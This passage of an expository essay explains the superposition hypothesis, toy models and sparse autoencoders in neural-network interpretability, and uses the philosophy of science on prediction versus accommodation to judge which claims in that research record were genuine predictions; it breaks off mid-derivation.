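# Prediction and accommodation in the record of superposition research

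## Superposition, dictionary learning and the dates that divide the record

Superposition is the hypothesis that an artificial neural network can represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions, with the drawback that the representations overlap. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent. Researchers at OpenAI named the phenomenon in 2020. In 2022 a group from Harvard and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built a theory of it from small artificial networks. Over the next two years several groups looked for it in language models, first in small ones and then in a commercial product.

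The theory was in print before most of the data came in, so we can separate the claims made before the results they describe (predictions) from those fitted to results already known (accommodations). Sorting them depends on the dates, on what the small networks of 2022 contained by design, and on what sparse autoencoders, the tool used in the later studies, can and cannot return.

### Neurons, features and directions

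A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and a list of m activations is a vector in an m-dimensional space. Where the network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, researchers call the positions in the list neurons. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

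Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning that they respond to one intelligible feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and described neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, and others that respond to dog heads whichever way the dog is facing. The same network also has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues ruled out the possibility that it was detecting something subtle that cats and cars have in common, because the images they generated to excite it as strongly as possible showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. Language models also have polysemantic neurons, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of one in a small model that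 fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Researchers had observed polysemantic neurons before the superposition hypothesis was proposed. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several examples. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that single neurons in vision models were no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. In 2020, Geva and colleagues counted an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. The hypothesis was meant to explain polysemantic neurons, so their existence doesn't count as one of its predictions.

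A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. The theory takes each feature to be a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed combination of neurons, and treats these directions rather than individual neurons as the natural units. (A single neuron is the simplest kind of direction.) If feature i has direction $W_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the activation vector is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$. Only this step from feature strengths to activations is linear, and each strength may be a very complicated function of the input.

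In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the main theoretical work, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature and settled on none of them with confidence. The definition they mostly had in mind was any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they admitted was slightly circular. The vaguer the definition of a feature, the harder it is to check a claim that a model holds "more features than dimensions".

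### Why rare features can share space

A space of m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to one another. A network that uses only those directions can read each feature without interference from the others. If the directions need only be almost at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with m. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use these almost perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. If W is the matrix whose columns are the directions of all the represented features, there is superposition when $W^TW$ has no inverse, which is always true when there are more columns than dimensions.

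Superposition causes interference, the false signal that one active feature adds to others whose directions overlap with its own. If the directions for "car" and "dog" overlap, a picture of a car also gives a faint reading on "dog". Superposition also makes neurons polysemantic, because when features outnumber neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron. But a polysemantic neuron does not imply superposition, since Bricken and colleagues constructed a case in which a neuron is polysemantic without it.

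Olah and colleagues had already explained why this drawback might be worthwhile for a network. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a clean car detector, which responds to wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron and spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. They argued that as long as cars and dogs do not appear together, a later layer can still distinguish them, and the network has saved a neuron for something else.

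Elhage and colleagues turned this remark about cars and dogs into a general condition. They defined feature sparsity, S, as the probability that a feature is absent from a given input, so a feature's density is 1 − S. They assumed that many features are rare. For example, most positions in an image show no dog head, and most tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads text) do not refer to Martin Luther King. If two independent features each occur in one input out of a hundred, storing either one is useful whenever it occurs, but the two occur together and interfere more strongly in only one input out of ten thousand. When only one feature is active, a network can use its nonlinearity to remove the weaker noise that remains, by subtracting a small threshold and letting the ReLU set negative values to zero.

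### The toy model of 2022

Whether training would actually find this bargain was an open question, and Elhage and colleagues built the smallest network they could to answer it. Their toy model takes in n numbers, squeezes them into m (with m smaller than n), and tries to get the original n back:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^TWx + b)$$

Each input number $x_i$ is one feature, and the column $W_i$ is the direction that feature receives in the small space. The vector b holds one adjustable constant, a bias, per feature. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by how much each feature matters:

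$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature i. The data are artificial. Each $x_i$ is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Nobody has to guess what the true features are, since the experimenters wrote them into the input.

The case of two features and one dimension can be worked out by hand. The network can keep the first feature and drop the second, with W = [1, 0], or point the two in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1]. In the second network, the input (0.8, 0) gives a hidden value h of 0.8. This expands to (0.8, −0.8), and the ReLU turns that into (0.8, 0), which matches the input. The network also recovers (0, 0.8) exactly. But (0.8, 0.8) gives h = 0, so the output is (0, 0) and both features are lost.

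If p is the density 1 − S and both features have importance 1, dropping the second feature and letting the bias fill in its average value gives an average loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$ per input. The opposed pair, even without a bias, has an average loss of $p^2/3$, because it errs only when both features are active. When the features are always on (p = 1), dropping one gives a much lower loss, 1/12 against 1/3. At p = 0.1 the losses are about 0.031 for dropping and 0.003 for the pair, so the pair's loss is about nine times smaller. At p = 0.01 it is roughly a hundred times smaller.

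Trained networks showed the same tradeoff in larger cases. With five features in two dimensions and dense data, the network stored only the two most important features, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. In a version with five dimensions and 20 features of steadily falling importance, superposition started among the less important features and reached the most important ones as sparsity rose.

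The ReLU turns out to be essential. Without it, the loss has roughly the form

$$\sum_i I_i(1-\|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum favors representing features, and the second penalizes every overlap between them. In a purely linear network the penalty always outweighs the benefit, so representing more features than there are dimensions never helps. Adding the ReLU changes the second sum to $\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i + b_j)^2$ for inputs with a single active feature, taken at full strength to simplify the formula. A negative overlap now adds no penalty, and a slightly negative bias can cancel a small positive overlap, which is why opposed pairs appear so early.

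Judging the record requires separating what the experimenters built in from what training produced. They used more features than dimensions, made the features sparse (usually all equally so), varied their importance, and had them occur independently of one another, although other experiments in the same paper relax the independence condition. They also chose to apply a ReLU at the output and to reuse W to reconstruct the input. Training determined how many features the network kept, whether they shared dimensions, what shapes they formed, and how abruptly the network switched from one solution to another.

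So the experiment showed that ordinary training produces superposition when features are sparse and the model has a nonlinearity. It could not show that a language model's features are sparse, or that they outnumber its dimensions, because those were assumptions. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The toy model gave researchers expectations about real networks that would have to be confirmed with other people's data.

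### Dictionary learning and the sparse autoencoder

In a real network, researchers can read the activations but don't know the features. Dictionary learning tries to find them by searching for a large set of directions, called the dictionary, such that each activation vector is close to a sum of just a few of them. A long list of numbers generally can't be recovered from a shorter list computed from it, but compressed sensing shows that recovery is often possible when most of the long list is zero. The sparsity that makes superposition practical for the network therefore also gives researchers a chance of recovering the features.

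The tool that caught on is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce another network's activations. It has two halves. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

The decoder then adds up the dictionary's directions $d_i$ in those proportions, $\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$. The loss, which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, write in its simplest form, also has two parts:

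$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first part penalizes bad reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, pushes most strengths to zero, and the constant α sets its weight relative to the first. Cunningham and colleagues hold the dictionary directions at a fixed length, since otherwise training could lower the penalty without setting more strengths to zero, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

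Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful algorithms for this problem but preferred the SAE, partly because it can handle billions of data points and partly because they worried that a very strong algorithm might find features that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE is built much like a layer of the model, so the two should be able to extract similar features.

On artificial data, where the true features are known, one can check whether an SAE finds the right directions. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, published by an AI safety company, describes a test on synthetic activations with twice as many true features as dimensions. With a suitable sparsity penalty, the SAE recovered nearly all of the true directions, even when its dictionary was up to eight times larger than the true set. The researchers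 had half expected it to reconstruct the data well but miss the features.

A language model's true features are not known in advance, and the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on one layer of 512 neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. An SAE set to find 34 million directions will return 34 million whether or not the model has that many (about 65% of them never became active in a sample of ten million tokens). A large dictionary is therefore no evidence that a model holds more features than dimensions. That evidence has to come from what the entries are like and what they do in the model. Even judging what the entries are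 like requires a control, since SAEs trained on networks with random weights score about as well on automated tests of interpretability as SAEs trained on trained networks, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025).

### The timeline and the two cut-off dates

The mathematics of superposition and dictionary learning is older than its application to language models. In January 2016, Arora, Li and colleagues argued in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* that the vector for an ambiguous word is a weighted sum of vectors for its senses. The vector for "tie", for example, combines vectors for the clothing, the drawn match and the physical act. They separated the senses with sparse coding, a form of dictionary learning, using about 2,000 shared directions that they called discourse atoms. They also used the word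 "superposition". But they studied a fixed table with one vector per word, while the later theory concerns activations that change with every input.

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) came closer in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They applied dictionary learning to the changing activations of BERT, a 12-layer language model, and found directions for particular senses of a word ("left" as in departed) and for patterns such as a run of adjectives. They used an older algorithm rather than an autoencoder.

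| Date | Work | What it studied |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Arora and colleagues | Word vectors, by sparse coding |
| 10 March 2020 | Olah and colleagues | An image classifier; "superposition" named |
| March 2021 | Yun and colleagues | BERT, by dictionary learning without an SAE |
| 14 September 2022 | Elhage and colleagues | The toy model |
| Mid-December 2022 | Conjecture | Synthetic data, then an SAE on a six-layer language model |
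| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models |
| 4 October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | SAEs on a one-layer language model |
| 21 May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues | SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet |

Two of these dates serve as cut-offs. The first is mid-December 2022, chosen to fall before any SAE on a language model. The first substantial results appeared in September 2023, but Conjecture had trained SAEs on a small language model nine months earlier. That attempt was inconclusive because the team's three indirect signs of whether a dictionary was the right size all looked too different from the synthetic case to read with confidence. A theorist could still have learned a little from it, and using the stricter date loses little because *Toy Models of Superposition* came out three months before it. Yun and colleagues had applied dictionary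 learning to a language model in 2021, so a claim from 2022 that it would find meaningful directions in such models already had some support.

The second cut-off is 21 May 2024, the date of the Claude 3 Sonnet study. It separates claims based on small models from findings in a production model. But publication dates show only when the public learned something, and the authors often knew it sooner. In October 2023, seven months before the cut-off, Bricken and colleagues wrote that they were hopeful about scaling SAEs up to the largest models, and added that they had preliminary results pointing that way. So a publication date can show that a claim came too late to be a prediction, but it cannot quite show that a claim was made before its authors had seen any of the evidence.

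With two cut-off dates, the same claim can be a prediction relative to one and an accommodation relative to the other. Claims about how features are arranged are an example. Bricken and colleagues used the term "isotropic superposition" for the picture they had drawn from the toy model, in which feature directions repel one another and end up roughly evenly spaced. In their one-layer model, however, the directions of related features clustered together. As they enlarged the dictionary from 512 to 4,096 to 16,384 features, a single feature for base64 (a way of writing computer data as text) split into three and then many more, all with similar directions. They then revised the theory, proposing that features that push the model towards similar outputs have similar directions, and that real models should show denser and more structured superposition than the toy model had. This revision is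 accommodation with respect to the one-layer model, because they had seen the clusters before they wrote the explanation.

For Claude 3 Sonnet, the same claim is a prediction, because it was published by October 2023 and Anthropic released the model in March 2024. Templeton and colleagues consistently found that the features whose directions lay nearest to a given feature had related meanings. Those near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, included features for particular places in San Francisco. The model was far larger than the earlier one and had played no part in the revision. It is harder to judge how strongly this result supports the claim. Both studies used SAEs, and if some of the clustering comes from how an SAE divides up activations, the same method would have produced it in any model. The clusters alone also don't confirm that similar outputs are the cause, as proposed,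 because there is a simpler possibility that related features tend to be active together.

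## How to tell a prediction from an accommodation

Dates were enough to classify the claim that related features have similar directions, because the researchers who made it had seen the clusters in one model and could not have seen them in the other. Other claims are harder to classify, because a theorist may know a result and not use it, or may adjust a theory to fit it without noticing. Philosophers of science have argued about such cases since at least the 1840s and have proposed several definitions of a novel prediction. An auditor who switches definitions from claim to claim can make almost any record look good, so the auditor has to choose one before scoring the claims.

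### Three standards of novelty

The simplest standard, the temporal one, counts a result as novel for a theory if nobody knew it when the theorist built the theory. Karl Popper held this view, and at first so did Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's philosophy of science into a method for judging whole lines of research. Applying the standard only requires comparing two dates. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), it makes the support a theory gets from a fact depend on when people learned the fact. If an astronomer had photographed starlight bending around the sun in 1900, general relativity would, by this standard, have lost its most famous confirmation, even though the theory and the bending of starlight would have been the same.

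In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed a heuristic standard for novelty, based on how the theorist arrived at the theory. A fact is novel by this standard if it was not part of the problem the theorist was trying to solve, even if it had long been known.

Use-novelty is a still looser standard. Evidence is use-novel if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, even if everybody already knew the evidence and the theorist wanted to explain it. John Worrall, who defended this standard from the 1970s on, later changed the test from whether the theorist used the evidence to whether building the theory required it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Worrall divides a theory into a core and free parameters, which are quantities the core leaves open. The wave theory of light, for example, does not specify the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can calculate it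 from the pattern of light and dark bands that appears when the light passes through two slits. The theory then fits the bands only because the physicist used them to find the wavelength, so the fit is no evidence that light is a wave. The fit supports the detailed theory, with the wavelength filled in, only if there is separate evidence for the core. If the physicist then uses that wavelength to correctly calculate the pattern for a single slit, that result supports the core as well.

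Use-novelty is harder to check than a date. In *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, Douglas and Magnus (2013) describe this as a drawback of the wider definition. Worrall's later version is a little easier to check because it depends on the published argument rather than on what the theorist had in mind, which nobody can inspect. A reader can go through the argument and see whether it still works without the result.

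### Mercury's perihelion

Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the sun, shifts slightly around the sun with each orbit. Newton's theory accounts for most of this motion but leaves about 43 arcseconds per century unexplained. Astronomers had known of the discrepancy for decades when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for it.

By the temporal standard, Einstein's explanation of Mercury's motion was an accommodation. It also seems to be one by Zahar's definition, because Einstein had hoped to explain the motion since at least 1907, which makes it part of the problem he was trying to solve. Yet Zahar called it a novel fact because Einstein had not used the known figure to construct the theory. The philosopher Michael Gardner pointed out that this standard differs from the one Zahar had defined, and named it use-novelty. By that standard, Einstein's theory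 successfully predicted Mercury's motion, if Zahar's history is right. Douglas and Magnus list the case as still in dispute, with John Earman and Clark Glymour disagreeing with Zahar.

Mercury's orbit counts more clearly as novel evidence for general relativity under Worrall's later version. The theory has no free parameter that anyone could have set from the orbit, so it doesn't matter what Einstein was thinking about. Alan Musgrave reached the same verdict by counting a consequence as novel if the best rival theory does not also imply it, and Newtonian mechanics did not imply the extra 43 arcseconds.

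Lakatos gave no single answer. In his 1970 essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, he treats Mercury's orbit as a known anomaly that Einstein's theory partly explained, and credits the theory with new content for the bending of light. Later he argues that a newly interpreted fact should count as a new fact. His example is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which implied a formula for the spectral lines of hydrogen that Johann Balmer had already found. This concession is dangerous for an audit because a theorist could then make any familiar observation count as novel by describing it in the theory's vocabulary. For instance, polysemantic neurons would count as a new fact once someone described them as features in superposition.

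A safer practice is to call a result a prediction only if the theorist neither knew nor used it, and to record a known but unused result separately as use-novel. The advance of Mercury's perihelion would count as use-novel, with full credit if the published derivation never relies on the observed value.

### Lakatos's criteria for a research program

A single claim can be a prediction or an accommodation, but theories change as results come in, and the changes need judging too. Lakatos therefore evaluated research programs, each a series of theories that share a hard core of claims the researchers have decided not to give up. In Newton's program, the core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When an observation conflicts with the theory, the researchers change something in the protective belt, the set of auxiliary assumptions such as the number of planets or the accuracy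 of a telescope. Lakatos thought this was reasonable because the core has testable consequences only in combination with the belt, so no experiment can refute the core alone.

A good program also has a positive heuristic, a partly worked-out plan for developing the belt. Newton began with a single point-like planet moving around a fixed point-like sun. He knew this model was false because his own third law requires the sun to move too, so he let both revolve around their common center of gravity. He then added more planets, gave the bodies size, made them spin and let the planets attract one another. According to Lakatos, Newton took the early steps to resolve theoretical difficulties, and looked more anxiously at the data only when he reached the planets' effects on one another. Such a plan matters for scoring because a change that researchers announced as the next step differs from one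 they made because of an awkward result.

Lakatos calls a series of theories theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some novel, unexpected fact that its predecessor did not, and empirically progressive if some of these predictions also turn out to be true. A program that meets both conditions is progressive. Otherwise it is degenerating, either because it predicts nothing new or because its bold predictions fail. Concluding from one white swan that all swans are white is not progress, because it only predicts more white swans. Lakatos required every change to add content, but the new predictions only had to be confirmed now and then.

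He also distinguished three ways in which an adjustment can be ad hoc. It is ad hoc₁ if it has no new testable consequences. Lakatos's example is Galileo's idea that the natural motion of objects on earth is circular, which ruled out nothing beyond what existing theories already did. An adjustment is ad hoc₂ if it has new consequences but none have been confirmed, as with a 1924 theory by Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater that failed in all its new predictions. (Zahar also put untested adjustments in this class, so a recent one may leave it if its new predictions are confirmed.) An adjustment is ad hoc₃ if some of its new predictions succeed but it has no real connection to the program's plan, which was Lakatos's complaint about Max Planck's 1900 radiation formula. He needed this last category because a researcher could otherwise make any theory "progress" by attaching an unrelated hypothesis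 that happened to be true.

None of these definitions depends on motive. Worrall observes that Neptune was ad hoc in the everyday sense, since John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier postulated it specifically to explain Uranus's irregular orbit. But their hypothesis also implied that a new planet could be observed, and astronomers found it. Revising a theory after a bad result is therefore not a fault in itself, but it matters whether the revision implies anything further and whether anyone has checked.

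The criteria allow a program a long time to succeed. The kinetic theory of heat trailed its rival for decades before it explained the jittering of small particles in a liquid in 1905. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* stresses that a degenerating program can recover, so any verdict holds only for the date it is given. Lakatos also thought that the objective reason for dropping a program is a rival that explains its successes and predicts more.

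### Why prediction might count for more

Popper and Lakatos gave a theory no credit for evidence that the theorist already had. Douglas and Magnus report that philosophers now broadly agree accommodated evidence gives some support, which leaves the question of why predicted evidence should give more.

One answer is that a successful prediction is evidence about the method behind it. In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Maher (1988) imagines someone who watches 99 tosses of an ordinary coin, reads the results back, and adds that the next toss will be heads. People give that an even chance. A second person writes down 100 results in advance, ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. People are then nearly certain that the last toss will be heads, although the hypothesis and the 99 results are the same in both cases, because the second person seems to have some way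 of knowing the results. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about one in 6 × 10²⁹, so even if only one person in a million has such a method, the 99 successes favor a method over luck by odds of roughly 6 × 10²³ to one.

If H is the hypothesis, E the evidence, and O the statement that the theorist's method already had E as an input, Maher's thesis is that

$$P(H \mid E, \text{not } O) > P(H \mid E, O)$$

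Maher proves this from a list of assumptions and shows that it can fail without them. For example, if we already know how reliable the method is, we learn nothing new about its reliability from another success.

Maher's historical case is the periodic table. Dmitri Mendeleev's 1871 version contained 62 elements and gaps for three more, whose properties he described in detail. Chemists were skeptical until two of the three were found. The Royal Society gave Mendeleev a medal in 1882, four years before the third was discovered. Two more elements added very little data to the original 62, so Maher concludes that chemists had come to trust Mendeleev's way of finding patterns. Historians disagree about how much the predictions persuaded people. Douglas and Magnus also note that some of Mendeleev's other predictions were wrong, so counting only the three famous elements makes his method look better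 than it was.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave a different answer in 2004, based on overfitting. Measurements contain random error, and a curve with enough adjustable terms can pass through every point, errors included. Such a curve will do badly on new data. If a theory does well on data that its author had not seen, it has probably not been overfitted. There is a formula for the same worry, the Akaike criterion, which scores a model M as

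$$\log P(\text{data} \mid L(M)) - k$$

where L(M) is the best-fitting curve the model allows and k is its number of adjustable parameters. When we can calculate this score for two theories, Hitchcock and Sober see no further reason to care which one came before the data. But Douglas and Magnus point out that for a theory in the full sense, such as Newtonian mechanics, it is often unclear what to count as a free parameter. The superposition hypothesis has the same problem, as there is no agreed k for "networks store features in overlapping directions". Where we can't count how much room a theory had to adjust, the date of a claim is a useful substitute.

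Deborah Mayo argues that predictions tend to be severe tests. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. Mayo discusses a study that compared many childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. With so many pairs, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance, and a researcher who picks those out afterwards has not tested anything severely. In another of Mayo's examples, someone calculates the average of a class's test scores. The hypothesis about the average comes entirely from the data, but it could hardly fit them if it were false. In interpretability, measuring a quantity in a trained network is like calculating the average, while searching thousands of learned features for a striking pattern is closer to the childhood study.

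### The case against, and some replies

In 1843 John Stuart Mill wrote that successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and that scientists should not be swayed by them. John Maynard Keynes explained in 1921 why they seem so impressive. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it, and that reason and the data together make a strong case. By contrast, a hypothesis invented to fit the data is supported only by the data. Keynes argued that if the early hypothesis was merely a guess, proposing it first adds no support.

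A related argument is that the probability of a theory given some evidence depends only on the theory and the evidence, so it doesn't matter which came first. Maher accepts the premise but rejects the conclusion, because the fact that someone predicted the result is itself evidence, and we are entitled to include it.

In *Against the Epistemic Value of Prediction Over Accommodation*, Collins (1994), among others, objects to making a theory's standing depend on what its author knew or intended. The author's biography can't change whether a theory logically implies a result. Even so, the Stanford entry on prediction quotes Collins as conceding that a record of prediction can be evidence about a theory's structure, and so give us an additional reason to believe the theory. Many defenders of prediction claim no more than this. Their view, weak predictivism, is that prediction is valuable as a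 sign of something else, such as a reliable method or the absence of overfitting.

Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, argues that even this gives prediction too much credit. If prediction beats accommodation, a theorist seems better off not knowing some of the evidence, which conflicts with the rule that one should use all the evidence one has. Syrjänen also argues that because many competing researchers make many attempts over a long period, a novel success is an unreliable sign of truth. Eric Barnes made a similar point about the coin tosses. In a large enough community of coin guessers, the one who gets them all right seems merely lucky, like a lottery winner. Syrjänen would ignore the history and judge how well the theory itself predicts, by its veridicality, specificity, scope and "counterfactual depth".

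This would probably be the better procedure for someone who understood a theory completely. Douglas and Magnus reply that scientists are never in that position. They need indirect signs because they can't see everything a theory implies or every adjustment its authors made. An outsider reading a few papers on neural networks needs them even more. The point about competition is harder to answer. The best response is to list every claim the theorists made, including those that failed and those nobody followed up, so that the lucky guesses appear next to the unlucky ones.

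Accommodation may be better than prediction in one respect. Dellsén (2021) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that accommodated data are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated. Researchers can also bias results without being dishonest, for instance when they have published a prediction and then judge by eye whether a cluster of features looks "related".

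### A worked example

Suppose an experiment has five possible outcomes, A to E. A rival theory treats them as equally likely and gives each a probability of 0.2. The theory under test comes in five versions, each of which gives 0.8 to its own favorite outcome and 0.05 to each of the other four. Nothing in the theory favors one version over another. Before the experiment, then, the theory as a whole gives outcome C a probability of

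$$0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.2$$

which is no better than the rival.

The experiment produces result C. The theorist then adopts version C and points out that it gave this result a probability of 0.8, four times the rival's. If the theory and its rival were equally credible at the start, their probabilities change as follows.

| Hypothesis | Before the result | Probability it gives to C | After the result |
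|---|---|---|---|
| Version C | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| The other four versions together | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| The rival | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Version C has become much more probable, but the other versions have become less probable by the same total amount, so the theory as a whole still has a probability of 0.5. The result shows which version to prefer if the theory is right, which is what Worrall meant by support that is conditional on the core.

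Now suppose that the theory's assumptions single out C, and that the theorist derives this and publishes it before the experiment. The whole theory now gives C a probability of 0.8, so the likelihood ratio against the rival is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and observing C raises the theory's probability from 0.5 to 0.8. The theorist also took a risk, because any other outcome would have given a ratio of 0.05/0.2 = 1/4 and lowered the probability to 0.2. If the theorist had chosen version C by drawing lots instead of deriving it, publishing the choice would not have helped the theory as a whole, as Keynes said of lucky guesses.

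The theorist who chose version C after seeing the result can still gain support for the theory from the next experiment. Version C now has four fifths of the theory's probability. If the next experiment has the same five outcomes, and the versions give them the same probabilities as before, the theory gives outcome C a probability of 0.65. If C occurs again, the ratio is 3.25. The revised claim about clustered features was in this position when it was tested on Claude 3 Sonnet.

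### Five questions for every claim

Claims about neural networks rarely come with probabilities, so a score can only be a rough likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 counts for the theory, a ratio of 1 makes no difference, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Five questions are enough to place most claims on this scale.

1. Is it dated? There should be a public text, with a date, from before the result. If there isn't, the claim counts as an accommodation, which is what Douglas and Magnus recommend whenever it is hard to tell. It can then support a particular version of the theory but not the core. If the text is early enough but its authors had already seen preliminary results, the score moves towards 1.

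2. Is it definite? A reader should be able to say in advance which results would have made the claim false. In the example, a vaguer theory might give 0.3 to each of three outcomes and 0.05 to each of the other two. If one of the three came up, the ratio would be 1.5 instead of 4. A claim that fits every outcome equally well scores 1 whatever happens.

3. Did the authors already know the result, and did they use it? If they did neither, the claim keeps its full score. If they knew the result but their argument works without it, the claim is use-novel and can keep most of its score, with some taken off because unconscious adjustment is hard to rule out. If they used the result to choose between versions of the theory, the score for the core is 1.

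4. Would a rival have expected it? If the rival also gave the outcome a probability of 0.8, the ratio is 1, even if the claim was early and precise. The rival need not be a worked-out theory. In this field it may be the suspicion that a sparse autoencoder would produce the same pattern on any network, including one with random weights.

5. What happened? A confirmed claim keeps the score it has after the first four questions, and more safely if people with no stake in it did the checking. A failed claim scores below 1, and the more definite it was, the further below. If only part of a claim held up, each part needs its own score. An untested claim scores 1 for now, however bold it is, and stays on the list.

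## What was on paper before each stage

A claim can count as a prediction only if it appears in a dated text. For the claims of 2022, the first version of *Toy Models of Superposition* posted in September 2022 on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, is a safer source than the paper's web page. The web page is dated 14 September 2022, but its authors kept editing it for at least three months without changing the date. Some of their edits describe results that the theory might otherwise get credit for predicting.

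### Why the version matters

In the first version of their paper, Elhage and colleagues traced the idea of superposition to the discovery of polysemantic neurons and to a 2019 study in which Cheung and colleagues asked whether one set of weights could hold several complete models. They did not mention Arora and colleagues' work on word vectors. On the current page, they call that work the earliest reference they know of, and they thank two people for pointing them to related work they had missed.

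The omission suggests that the theory was built without Arora's result, so that result can count as use-novel support. It also means that part of the account had been in print for more than six years. Anyone reading only the current page would probably assume that the theory started from Arora's work.

The edits about dictionary learning matter more. In September 2022 the authors described the search for feature directions as a fairly standard sparse coding problem, then spent most of the passage on its difficulties. They did not propose using a sparse autoencoder. In a subsection added later, they report that Conjecture's researchers had some success with a sparse autoencoder on artificial data, and they call the situation "quite optimistic". A reader who relied on the date at the top of the page would wrongly place this optimism three months before Conjecture published its trial.

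They also added a sentence to the introduction saying that superposition is the "ground truth" in the toy model, not just a useful interpretation after the fact. This is correct because the experimenters chose the toy model's features, but it doesn't carry over to a language model. None of these edits is improper, and most credit other people's work, but they make the page useless for dating a claim.

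### Four facts the authors already knew

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the best way to validate their toy models was to compare them with what people had observed in real networks. They listed four points of agreement, all of which they knew about when they wrote the paper.

Polysemantic neurons were known before superposition was proposed. The basic toy model can't reproduce them because its hidden layer has no neurons in the relevant sense: one can rotate the hidden activations, and the weights to match, without changing any output. "Toy Models of Superposition" therefore also reports a variant with a ReLU in the hidden layer, trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. When each feature was active at least 30% of the time, every neuron served a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons had begun to mix features, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic.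 This shows that superposition can explain polysemantic neurons, but it adds no support beyond that, since superposition was proposed to explain them.

Real layers also often mix monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, as this network did at intermediate densities such as 1%. The experimenters knew this about real networks but had not built it into the toy one, so it counts as use-novel evidence. It is weak evidence, though, because almost any theory in which neurons differ would allow a mixture.

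The authors mention a more specific resemblance outside their list. Many neurons in the absolute-value network gave a large weight to one feature and small weights to a few others. Such a neuron appears to respond to a single feature at its strongest activations and to a mix of features at weaker ones. Some of the same authors had reported language-model neurons like this earlier in 2022. Of the facts already known, this is probably the best evidence, because the setup wasn't designed to produce it and a rival theory would give less reason to expect it.

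The remaining two points are about where polysemantic neurons occur. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggested that this is because later layers detect higher-level things, which are rarer. A floppy ear, for example, appears in fewer places than an edge does. In transformers, the design behind today's language models, the neurons sit in layers called MLPs, and the paper reported from experience that those in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic. It suggested that this layer may work out which meaning a token has, such as whether "die" is English, German, Dutch or Afrikaans. Features that specific would be very rare. Both explanations depend on what the paper called a major prediction of its model, that superposition and polysemanticity increase as features get sparser.

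### Why rarer features should overlap more

We can derive the direction of this effect from the toy model with two equally important features and one dimension. The losses of its two storage schemes, stated earlier without proof, follow from simple averages. An active feature has an average value of 1/2 and an average square of 1/3. If we include inputs where the feature is absent, these averages become p/2 and p/3 at density p.

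If the network drops one feature and guesses its average, the cost is that feature's variance:

$$\frac{p}{3}-\left(\frac{p}{2}\right)^2=\frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4}$$

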